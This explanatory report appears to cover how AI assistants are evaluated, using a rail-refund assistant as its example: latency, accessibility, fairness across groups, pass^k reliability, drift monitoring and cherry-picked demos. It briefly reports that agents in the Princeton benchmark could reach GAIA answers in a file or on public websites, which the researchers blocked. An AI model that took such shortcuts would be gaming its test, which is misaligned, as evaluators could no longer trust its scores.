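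Slower streamed answers did not win detectably more votes. In 324,029 conversations from the French dataset, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about one to two minutes. Chen and colleagues also found, in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, that people were less likely to continue after a slower reply, but most of that drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest. When they looked only at slowdowns caused by busy servers, the effect was clear for older GPT-3.5 models but not for newer ones. The French dataset contains only completed answers, so it can't show who gave up while waiting. In either dataset, a user who asks nothing more may already have the answer.

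How long people will wait seems to depend on what they expect to get. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed logs from two tools in Asta, an AI research service. One finds papers in a median of 34 seconds, and the other writes reports in a median of 129 seconds. The share of users who stopped using the report tool stayed near 11% for waits of up to five minutes. For the paper finder, the share rose by a tenth once a reply took more than a minute. Errors were associated with much larger losses. Only 10% of people who met an error on first use came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt worked. This doesn't prove that the errors drove people away, since unusual requests may both fail more often and come from people with less use for the tool. Still, a company that makes its assistant faster by letting more requests fail could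 easily lose more users to errors than it keeps through faster replies.

*QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also found that accuracy had the largest effect on users' ratings, followed by the speed of the text. The experiment collected 15,174 usable ratings of answers with different speeds, pauses and levels of accuracy. Most people tolerated a three-second pause, but ratings fell with pauses of five or seven seconds. However, the inaccurate answers contained substantial errors. Passengers will notice a seven-second pause more easily than a refund calculated from the wrong band, so their ratings could favour a fast assistant that makes subtle mistakes.

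Age may also matter. *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience* describes an experiment in which 160 people in Taiwan used a companionship chatbot. Younger adults preferred replies after about 3 seconds, while older adults preferred to wait 10 to 60 seconds. A slower pace may suit a friendly conversation, but an older passenger who wants a refund might prefer a quick reply.

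## Whether people with different needs can use it

A passenger who uses a screen reader may not know that a rail company's assistant has replied. Another may hear the reply but get the wrong refund because the assistant misunderstood their speech. Evaluators need to test for these problems separately, since an interface that everyone can operate may still give some groups worse answers.

### One exchange without a mouse or a screen

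The usual standard for interfaces is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by W3C, the web's main standards body. W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* lists the nine criteria that the current version added in October 2023. Each criterion has a level, A, AA or AAA, and laws that refer to the guidelines generally require levels A and AA. Several criteria apply to the delayed passenger's claim.

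| Moment in the chat | What has to work | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | No puzzle or memory test without help or an alternative | 3.3.8 (AA) |
| Finding the assistant | The chat button comes in the same order on every page | 3.2.6 (A) |
| Moving around by keyboard | The controls follow an order that makes sense | 2.4.3 (A) |
| Seeing the selected control | The chat window doesn't completely cover it | 2.4.11 (AA) |
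| Waiting for a reply | The screen reader can announce "Searching…" | 4.1.3 (AA) |
| Saying "Click Confirm claim" | The button's name in the code includes those words | 2.5.3 (A) |
| Tapping the button | It is at least 24 by 24 pixels or has enough space around it | 2.5.8 (AA) |

Keyboard users press Tab to move the focus, which determines which control responds to the next key. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.3 Focus Order (Level A)* explains that the focus order must preserve the page's meaning. If the focus jumped to the top after every reply, the passenger would have to tab through the whole conversation to reach the confirmation button. If a developer had named that button "submit" in the code, the voice command "Click Confirm claim" would fail, a problem described in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)*.

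Chat replies appear without a page reload, so a screen reader may stay silent unless the code marks the new text. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* defines a status message as information about a result, a wait, progress or an error that appears without moving the focus. "18 results returned" is a status message but the list of results isn't, so "The assistant has replied" would count but the reply itself might not. A better solution for chats, from W3C's *Technique ARIA23*, is to mark the conversation as a log so that screen readers announce each new message.

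A product can therefore meet the criterion and still be awkward to use. It could announce that a reply has arrived but make the passenger search for it. It could also show no waiting message, because the criterion only covers messages the developer chooses to display.

Streaming makes this harder because a screen reader may read fragments aloud as they arrive. One solution is to stream the text on screen but pass only complete sentences to the screen reader. W3C warns that too many announcements make an application "chatty" and recommends testing with users to find the right amount.

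### What automated checkers can detect

Automated checkers search a page's code for known faults, such as a button without a label or text with too little contrast. They can't tell whether a label is helpful, so ten buttons that all say "Copy" would pass. They also usually check the page as it loads, and Silktide, which sells a checker, points out that the assistant's replies don't exist yet. Many companies buy their chat window from a supplier, and Deacon (2026), in *Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility*, warns that scanners often skip these windows because of how they're embedded in the page.

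A chatbot can score well on an automated accessibility check and still have serious accessibility faults. Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, examined 106 chatbots with three automated tools and one that also guides manual checks. More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility issue, yet the average accessibility score from Lighthouse, Google's checker, was 87 out of 100. Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights scores correlated at 0.86, but PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

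Independent accessibility checkers can contradict each other. The 2026 review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* includes an older comparison in which Google's Bard passed one checker, but another found 26 errors in its accessibility markup. ChatGPT failed the first checker, but the second found no such errors.

Some teams now have an AI agent operate the screen reader. The agent can reach replies that a scanner misses, but Steenhout (2026) argues in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?* that a success shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup. It doesn't show how much effort the route would take a person.

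### Four assistants with a screen reader

In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025), three blind and two sighted experts examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The tasks were to write a prompt, read the reply and ask for more detail, and find and copy an earlier reply. All four products scored above 90% in Lighthouse, an automated testing tool, but the blind experts' experience varied widely.

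| Product | During the wait | When the reply was ready | Moving between replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announced that it was generating a response | Read aloud automatically | Headings such as "You said" |
| Copilot | Silence | Read aloud automatically | Headings such as "You said" |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", but the user had to find the text | Headings containing each question |
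| Perplexity | "Pending", but not always | The user had to find the text | No headings |

Perplexity's lack of headings matters because many screen-reader users navigate by them. In a 2026 survey of 1,780 screen-reader users by the American nonprofit WebAIM, 67.8% said they would try headings first to find information on a long page, according to Accessible & Usable's *スクリーンリーダー利用に関するトレンド* (2026). One expert worked around this by searching for the word "Response", which appears before each answer, but a beginner might not think of doing that.

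Leporini and colleagues found all four products generally usable, and every control was reachable by keyboard. But the blind experts each had more than 20 years' experience with the JAWS screen reader, so the study probably understates the difficulties of less experienced users. It also didn't measure completion times or success rates.

These products have changed since, sometimes for the worse. In July 2026, blind users described broken menus in a forum thread, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, although one offered a workaround. PageLive's audit of claude.ai found that the site didn't announce when a response was complete. The audit's author develops a browser extension that addresses such faults, so has an interest in finding them. Neither source shows how many people had trouble, but both describe faults that the rail company could check for after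 every update.

Companies' own accessibility reports cover only part of the market. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found no public report for ChatGPT and one for Claude's enterprise iPhone app. Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) covers the web version and lists tests with the screen reader NVDA in Chrome on Windows. Only 17.3% of respondents to WebAIM's screen reader survey mainly used NVDA with Chrome, while 31.2% mainly used JAWS with Chrome.

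### Whether every group gets equally good answers

None of these interface checks shows whether the answers are right. Suppose the rail assistant answers 90% of messages correctly. It could be getting 92% right for nine users in ten and 72% right for the tenth:

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%

The smaller group would then get wrong answers three and a half times as often. This kind of difference is realistic, since the chatbots in the BBC news test did about ten points worse in Hindi than in other languages.

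Stratified sampling reveals such a gap only if the sample from each group is large enough. If the assistant got 14 of 20 messages from the smaller group right, its true rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Evaluators should therefore decide how large a gap they need to detect before they choose the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number per group is:

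n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups.

| Larger group | Smaller group | Overall rate | Messages needed from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 72% | 90% | 55 |
| 91% | 81% | 90% | 186 |
| 90.5% | 85.5% | 90% | 660 |

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one gap will look significant, so evaluators should check any suspicious gap on new messages.

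Evaluators can separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the question by testing several versions of the same request against one reference answer. A request about the 47-minute delay might be written in standard English, a regional dialect, Hindi and the spelling of a dyslexic passenger. People from each group should write the versions, because a language model may exaggerate how the group writes. The company also needs real messages from each group, because groups ask about different things. Wheelchair users, for instance, ask about ramps more often than other passengers do.

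For spoken requests, evaluators should compare completed claims as well as word error rates, using recordings of people who stammer or have slurred speech. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If the assistant hears "My train was fifty minutes late" as "My train is fifty minutes late", the error rate is 17% and the mistake is harmless. If it hears "fifteen" instead of "fifty", the error rate is the same but the passenger loses the refund. Evaluators should also check whether the assistant mistakes a long pause for the end of the request.

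In *Can your AI pass the accessibility test?*, Gustafson cites Microsoft data showing that users abandoned 37% of voice-started Copilot tasks partway through. This may indicate a problem, but it doesn't identify who has it. Without the same figure for typed tasks, or for people with speech impairments, nobody can tell how much of the abandonment was due to speech recognition.

Some readers may also be unable to use a correct answer. The rail company could ask people with dyslexia or limited literacy to read a reply and then say how much money they will get and when they must claim. It should also test what happens to deaf passengers when the assistant can't resolve a request, because a transfer to a telephone queue may be useless to them. Studies of these groups are harder to find than studies of blind users. Silktide also observes that chatbot testing rarely covers cognitive and psychiatric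 disabilities.

### Checking a description of something you cannot see

Blind people also use assistants to describe photos, labels and documents, where mistakes are particularly hard to notice. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes a study with 15 blind and low-vision people who had used such tools. They rated the descriptions' reliability 4.56 out of 7 on average, and checked doubtful descriptions by retaking the photo, trying another tool or asking someone.

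Each check has limits. A second photo can fix blur or a finger over the lens, but the model may misread the same unusual typeface twice. Another app helps less if it runs on the same model. Asking a person is probably the most dependable check, but the user then loses some of the independence the tool was supposed to provide.

SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes two cases from a report by the American Foundation for the Blind. One tool read the label on a tube of skin medication and produced instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. The user noticed the error because the instructions were absurd. Another tool misread tax forms, and its user said the errors would have caused serious filing mistakes if a person hadn't checked. On Adobe's scale, an error that a sighted person would spot at a glance can become Severity 0 for someone who can't see the page.

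Exploring an image by touch, layer by layer, may help blind people question AI descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) summarises earlier research in which blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images this way instead of reading a caption. As with refusals, evaluators should count both kinds of mistake, in this case the errors participants miss and the correct descriptions they reject. They could do this by giving participants a mix of correct and incorrect descriptions.

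Screen reader users can more easily check an assistant's claims about a page's layout if the page is coded properly, because the screen reader can then list its headings and buttons. A blind passenger can search for a button if the assistant gives its name, such as "Confirm claim", but not if it only says "Press the green button on the right".

Long descriptions make checking slower. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, an app that describes photos for blind people. The app often gave long answers instead of the detail the user wanted. Tests of such assistants should record how long it takes the user to get that detail, such as a platform number, as well as whether it is right.

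### Benefits, and people who never get in

For some people, an assistant removes a barrier that other software created. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, who has limited dexterity and usually needs about 45 minutes to make a simple table in Microsoft Word. With ChatGPT, she can make one with a single spoken instruction. This is one person's account and doesn't include the time spent checking the table, but even if that took ten minutes, she would still save about half an hour.

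Other people can't start a conversation because the assistant requires an account, an app or a recent phone. An assistant that works on only one type of phone can exclude more people in some regions than in others. Among WebAIM's respondents, 84% in North America used Apple mobile devices, compared with 34% in Africa and the Middle East.

Success rates normally leave out people who can't use the assistant at all. If 150 of 1,000 passengers who need help can't install the app or sign in, and the assistant answers 90% of the other 850 correctly, 765 get a correct answer. That is 76.5% of everyone who needed help.

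### Legal duties

In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025, to a range of products and services, including those from companies based outside the EU. It doesn't single out AI assistants, so whether it covers one depends on the service the assistant is part of. A separate directive covers public-sector websites and apps. The technical standard for both laws is EN 301 549. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) explains that a new version, published in September, moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 at level AA. It should take legal effect on December 16, 2026. From then on, organisations that meet the new version will be legally presumed to comply with both laws. The rules on status messages and spoken button names won't change, because WCAG 2.1 already contained them.

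Public bodies' websites and apps in the UK have had to meet WCAG 2.2 since October 2024, according to Somerset Council's guidance. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also requires service providers, including private companies, to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

The US has delayed its accessibility rule for state and local governments. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives governments serving at least 50,000 people until April 26, 2027 to comply. Smaller governments have until April 26, 2028, and the standard is WCAG 2.1 level AA, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*. The rule doesn't cover private companies, whose duties come from other parts of disability law.

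## Whether the assistant performs the same way every time

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an assistant performs across repeats, rewordings, faults and time. Measuring it requires asking each question more than once, because a single answer shows only how the assistant did on that attempt. The rail assistant may answer the question about the 47-minute delay correctly on Tuesday and wrongly on Wednesday, or quote two passengers different refunds in the same minute.

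### Why the same question can get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, leaving out the least likely words. A different word early on can lead to a different search and then a different answer.

Developers can often turn this randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Small differences remain because computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in rounding may change which one the model picks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found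 that results still varied between attempts at temperature zero. They couldn't set the temperature for the reasoning models they tested.

The things the assistant depends on also change. A search engine may return different pages the next day, an editor may rewrite the delay rules, and the supplier may update the model. A fault in the servers that run the model can damage some replies without affecting others.

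Evaluators can separate these causes by repeating a question both within a few minutes and over several days. If the rail assistant gets the refund right in eight of ten attempts on Monday morning, random sampling is the likely cause. If all ten attempts are right on Monday and all ten are wrong on Tuesday, something changed overnight, and a record of the model version and the retrieved pages will help the company find out what.

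### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If evaluators have run the task n times and counted c successes, they can estimate both:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the second formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If the rail assistant files a claim correctly in 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. With only two failures, every group of three contains a success, so pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the success rate would put pass^3 at 51%, but that method overestimates it on average.

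Evaluators calculate these figures for each task and then average them over all tasks. Starting from the overall average would hide the difference between these two imaginary assistants:

| | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 | Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails the tenth |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
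| pass^8 | 43% (0.9⁸) | 90% |

pass@8 is the right measure if somebody can check eight attempts and keep the best, as a programmer with good software tests can. pass^8 is the right one if eight passengers with the same delay each need a correct refund.

The steady assistant is easier to use safely because the company can find the task it always fails (journeys with two tickets, for example) and avoid all its errors by sending those requests to staff. This wouldn't work for the erratic assistant, which might fail on any request. A short test can also make the erratic assistant look perfect. If each assistant tries ten different tasks once, the erratic one has a 35% chance of passing them all, while the steady one will always fail its bad task.

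But the steady assistant is safer only if the company finds the task it fails on and deals with it. If it always fails on requests for a wheelchair ramp, passengers who need one will fail however often they try. With the erratic assistant, a passenger can succeed on a second attempt, provided something reveals that the first one failed. For a harmless lookup, one automatic retry would raise success from 90% to 99%. Retrying a refund claim is riskier because the first attempt may have gone through.

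Running the same test twice is enough to tell the two assistants apart. In a test of 200 messages, the erratic one would get a different result the second time on about 36 messages, and the steady one on none.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs test only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people to divide reliability into four qualities. Their paper, first posted in February 2026 and published in final form at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year, assesses these qualities with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

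| Quality | Measure | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between attempts in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between attempts in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
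| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and field names ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher confidence score than a random failure |
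| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity of violations, in tasks that had any |

Outcome consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady assistant would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

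An assistant can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. For example, an assistant that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

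The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted the 26 airline tasks in the cleaned version of τ-bench. The researchers repeated the tasks and reworded the requests in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tools fail and changed the format of dates and data. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

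Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to do a task.

Rewording requests caused more trouble than technical faults did, particularly on GAIA. In an airline task, a reworded request still leads to a small set of possible actions, while on the open web it can start a different search. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that minor changes to a task could make an agent's strategy fail even when the agent had the knowledge to succeed.

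The good scores for technical faults may partly reflect a mild test. The researchers injected faults into 20% of calls, but the code printed in the paper retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the stated probabilities, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle an hour-long outage of the claims system.

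Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but they didn't reliably get better at identifying which answers were wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A rail company that planned to send low-confidence replies to staff would need to check that the confidence scores help separate wrong replies from right ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, which the rail assistant must avoid.

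### Whether reliability has really lagged behind accuracy

The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. On τ-bench, the comparison between two OpenAI models released four months apart is more favourable, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

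| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability rose by 0.08. These gains can't be compared directly because the scales differ. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Almost every agent scores well on robustness, which leaves less room for the overall reliability score to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. The share of failed attempts fell by 48%, and the gap between the reliability score and 1 fell by about 42%.

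The outcome-consistency scores also rest on very few tasks. The paper reports five attempts per task, but five attempts at 26 tasks can't produce the accuracy figures in the table. Three attempts fit those figures exactly, and also fit the published scores for outcome consistency and compliance. If there were three attempts per task, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the improvement in outcome consistency is a difference of one task.

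The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 succeeded on all three attempts at 12 or 13 tasks, and GPT-5.5 at 18 or 19. So pass^3 rose from 50% or less to about 70%, at least as much as accuracy did. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this gain because a task the agent always fails scores the same as one it always completes. On the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and one with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.81.

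Rabanser and colleagues chose these measures before running the experiments, to separate how an agent fails from how often it fails. By those measures, their claim holds for these models, most clearly on GAIA. But pass^k is a better measure for a company that wants to know whether every passenger will get the right refund, and it improved a lot on τ-bench.

Two tests, one with only 26 tasks, are also a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. Results can differ greatly between tests even for one model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives consistency scores of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. An outside review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, raised further objections to the first version:

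- Equal weights may not suit a bank, which cares more about harm than about varying costs.
- Asking a model for its own confidence is a poor way to measure predictability.
- A model grader judged the harm, and its own accuracy is uncertain.
- Some measures may be correlated, so the overall score could count the same quality twice.

The final paper acknowledges several of these limits and adds that the team used only one agent program for each test. Running the same models in other programs could give different results.

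A more basic objection is that reliability will follow once models are accurate enough, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the first version, reply that high-stakes autonomous work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on track for that. They concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

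The post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency is out of date because the first version's formula gave a task zero whenever its results were mixed. The final version's figures replace it. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file or on public websites, and blocked both routes. The newest models on the tracker date from April and May 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its scores can't establish how reliable current assistants are.

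How much reliability an assistant needs depends partly on who checks its work. If one in ten draft replies is wrong, a rail employee who reviews them all can catch it, even if nobody can predict which one it will be. If an assistant pays refunds without review, nobody can catch its errors before the money is sent. For some tasks, variation is useful. People who want ideas for a day trip would be badly served by an assistant that always suggested the same three towns.

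### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact tested leading chatbots daily for ten weeks in 2026 and measured how their answers changed over time. Staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

The graders judged whether each answer was factual, open about its sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and balanced on civic questions. They defined consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways, so a change in the answer's wording alone doesn't count against a chatbot.

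The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and dependably. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, none repeated the central falsehood behind the question. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The newer results are better, but the two tests used different tasks, so they don't show that the chatbots improved.

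Chatbots presented old information as current or failed to account for changes in policies or figures. They were also inconsistent about naming their sources, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. These failures, along with the mistakes about the UK's four nations, could mislead someone who asked only once.

A single day's test would probably miss many such failures. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days, a one-day test has a 5% chance of catching the error, while 70 daily tests have a 97% chance. Even with daily testing, 22 questions chosen by fact-checkers are too few to estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer.

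Asking a question once a day also can't show why the answer changed. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have found a better page, received an update or sampled different words. Repeating the question a few times each day would help distinguish these causes.

A consistent answer can be out of date. If the government changes an allowance on Monday, a chatbot that gives the same figure on Sunday and Tuesday is consistent, but at least one of its answers is wrong. Each reference answer therefore needs a start date and an end date, and graders should count a changed answer as an inconsistency only if the facts stayed the same.

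### Watching for decline after release

The rail company could adapt this method by sending its 200 test messages to the live assistant every night. It would need to decide how large a drop should set off an alarm.

Suppose the assistant is like the erratic one and gets each message right with probability 0.9. On a typical night it will answer 180 correctly, but chance alone will often move the total by four or five. An alarm that goes off at 171 or fewer will give a false alarm about every five weeks. If accuracy then falls to 87%, the alarm has roughly a 30% chance of going off each night, so the company should notice within several days. A higher threshold would catch the decline sooner but produce more false alarms.

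A steady assistant is much easier to monitor. If it gets the same 180 messages right every night, a single new failure shows that something changed. Consistency is therefore worth tracking as well as accuracy, because when an assistant becomes more erratic, later problems are harder to detect.

Nightly tests can't cover everything passengers ask, so the company can also watch live signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answer, such as the number of tool calls per conversation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest such signals as possible early warnings, though they present this as a subject for research, not a proven method. A sudden rise in calls might mean that a tool is failing, or that a storm has delayed hundreds of trains.

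### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of them.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From August 5, with the first fix on September 4 | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
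| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained obvious errors |
| Faulty word selection | From late August, with fixes on September 4 and 12 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token |

At first, the misrouting fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, only one or two messages in a nightly test of 200 would have gone to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests between servers made the problem worse, and it peaked on August 31, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour.

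The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average doesn't show. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their next messages were then likely to go to the same server, so some people had a run of poor replies while others saw nothing wrong. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where a company bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

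The third fault was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on what other operations the computer was running, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed that workaround, because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

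Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system and sent the change to a small group. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting. According to Anthropic, one reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on evaluations with much random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different services, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

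Willison (2025) notes in *9th September 2025* that another serving fault had already affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's public log of the later incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marks it as resolved on September 17. The misrouting fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's service then, so a company that bought Claude there couldn't rely on that date.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve real users. But in spring 2026, its checks again missed faults that users had noticed, this time in Claude Code. Those faults came from changes to the product, so testing the servers more closely would not necessarily have caught them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing accounts of both episodes, and these accounts aren't evidence that its service is less reliable than that of companies that disclose less.

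Because of the misrouting fault, the rail company should start a new conversation for each of the 200 messages in its nightly test and spread them over the day. If the messages all go through one conversation, they may all reach the same server, whether healthy or faulty. The company should also save the time, model name and full reply for each message, so that when a passenger complains about an answer from Tuesday, engineers can compare it with the test replies from that day.

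## Why curated demonstrations are weak evidence

People usually form their first impression of an assistant from a launch video, a stage presentation or a shared screenshot, rather than from test results. These are curated demonstrations, which are examples of an assistant's output that someone chose to show through a selection process viewers cannot see. A genuine example can still be a poor guide to the assistant's usual performance, because bad assistants also sometimes produce good answers.

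### What one chosen success reveals

Suppose the rail company wants to film its assistant filing a refund claim. It makes 20 attempts and shows the best one. If the assistant succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%

An assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly produce a good clip too, so the clip barely helps a viewer tell the two apart. The likelihood ratio measures how much the clip helps by dividing the probability of seeing it with the better assistant by the probability of seeing it with the worse one.

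| What the viewer sees | Probability at 20% success | Probability at 95% success | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success chosen from 20 attempts | 98.8% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |
| One random attempt, which succeeds | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Ten random attempts, which all succeed | 0.00001% | 60% | 5.8 million |

A viewer who initially thinks a clip is equally likely to come from either assistant should put the probability that it came from the better one at 50.3% after seeing the chosen clip, and at 83% after seeing one random success. A random failure would be stronger evidence than a random success, because it is 16 times as likely to come from the worse assistant.

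Viewers seldom know how many attempts a company made. With five attempts, the ratio for a chosen success would be about 1.5. Showing more clips doesn't help much if the company chose them all, because the worse assistant has a 99.8% chance of producing at least ten successes in 100 attempts. Unplanned selection has much the same effect, as when thousands of people try a new assistant and post only the replies that impressed them.

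The 98.8% is the assistant's pass@20, but its pass^5 is only 0.03%.

### How much a clean record proves

Ten random successes all but rule out an assistant that succeeds 20% of the time, but they favour a 95% assistant over an 85% one by only about 3 to 1. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high a failure rate a clean record still allows. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* random trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

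*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Random trials without a failure | Upper limit, exact | Upper limit, rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An assistant that fails one request in ten would still pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time. Thirty successes put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate only if the trials were chosen at random. They set no such limit if a company picked them from an unknown number of attempts, and if all 30 used the same request, the limit applies only to that request.

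### What the finished clip leaves out

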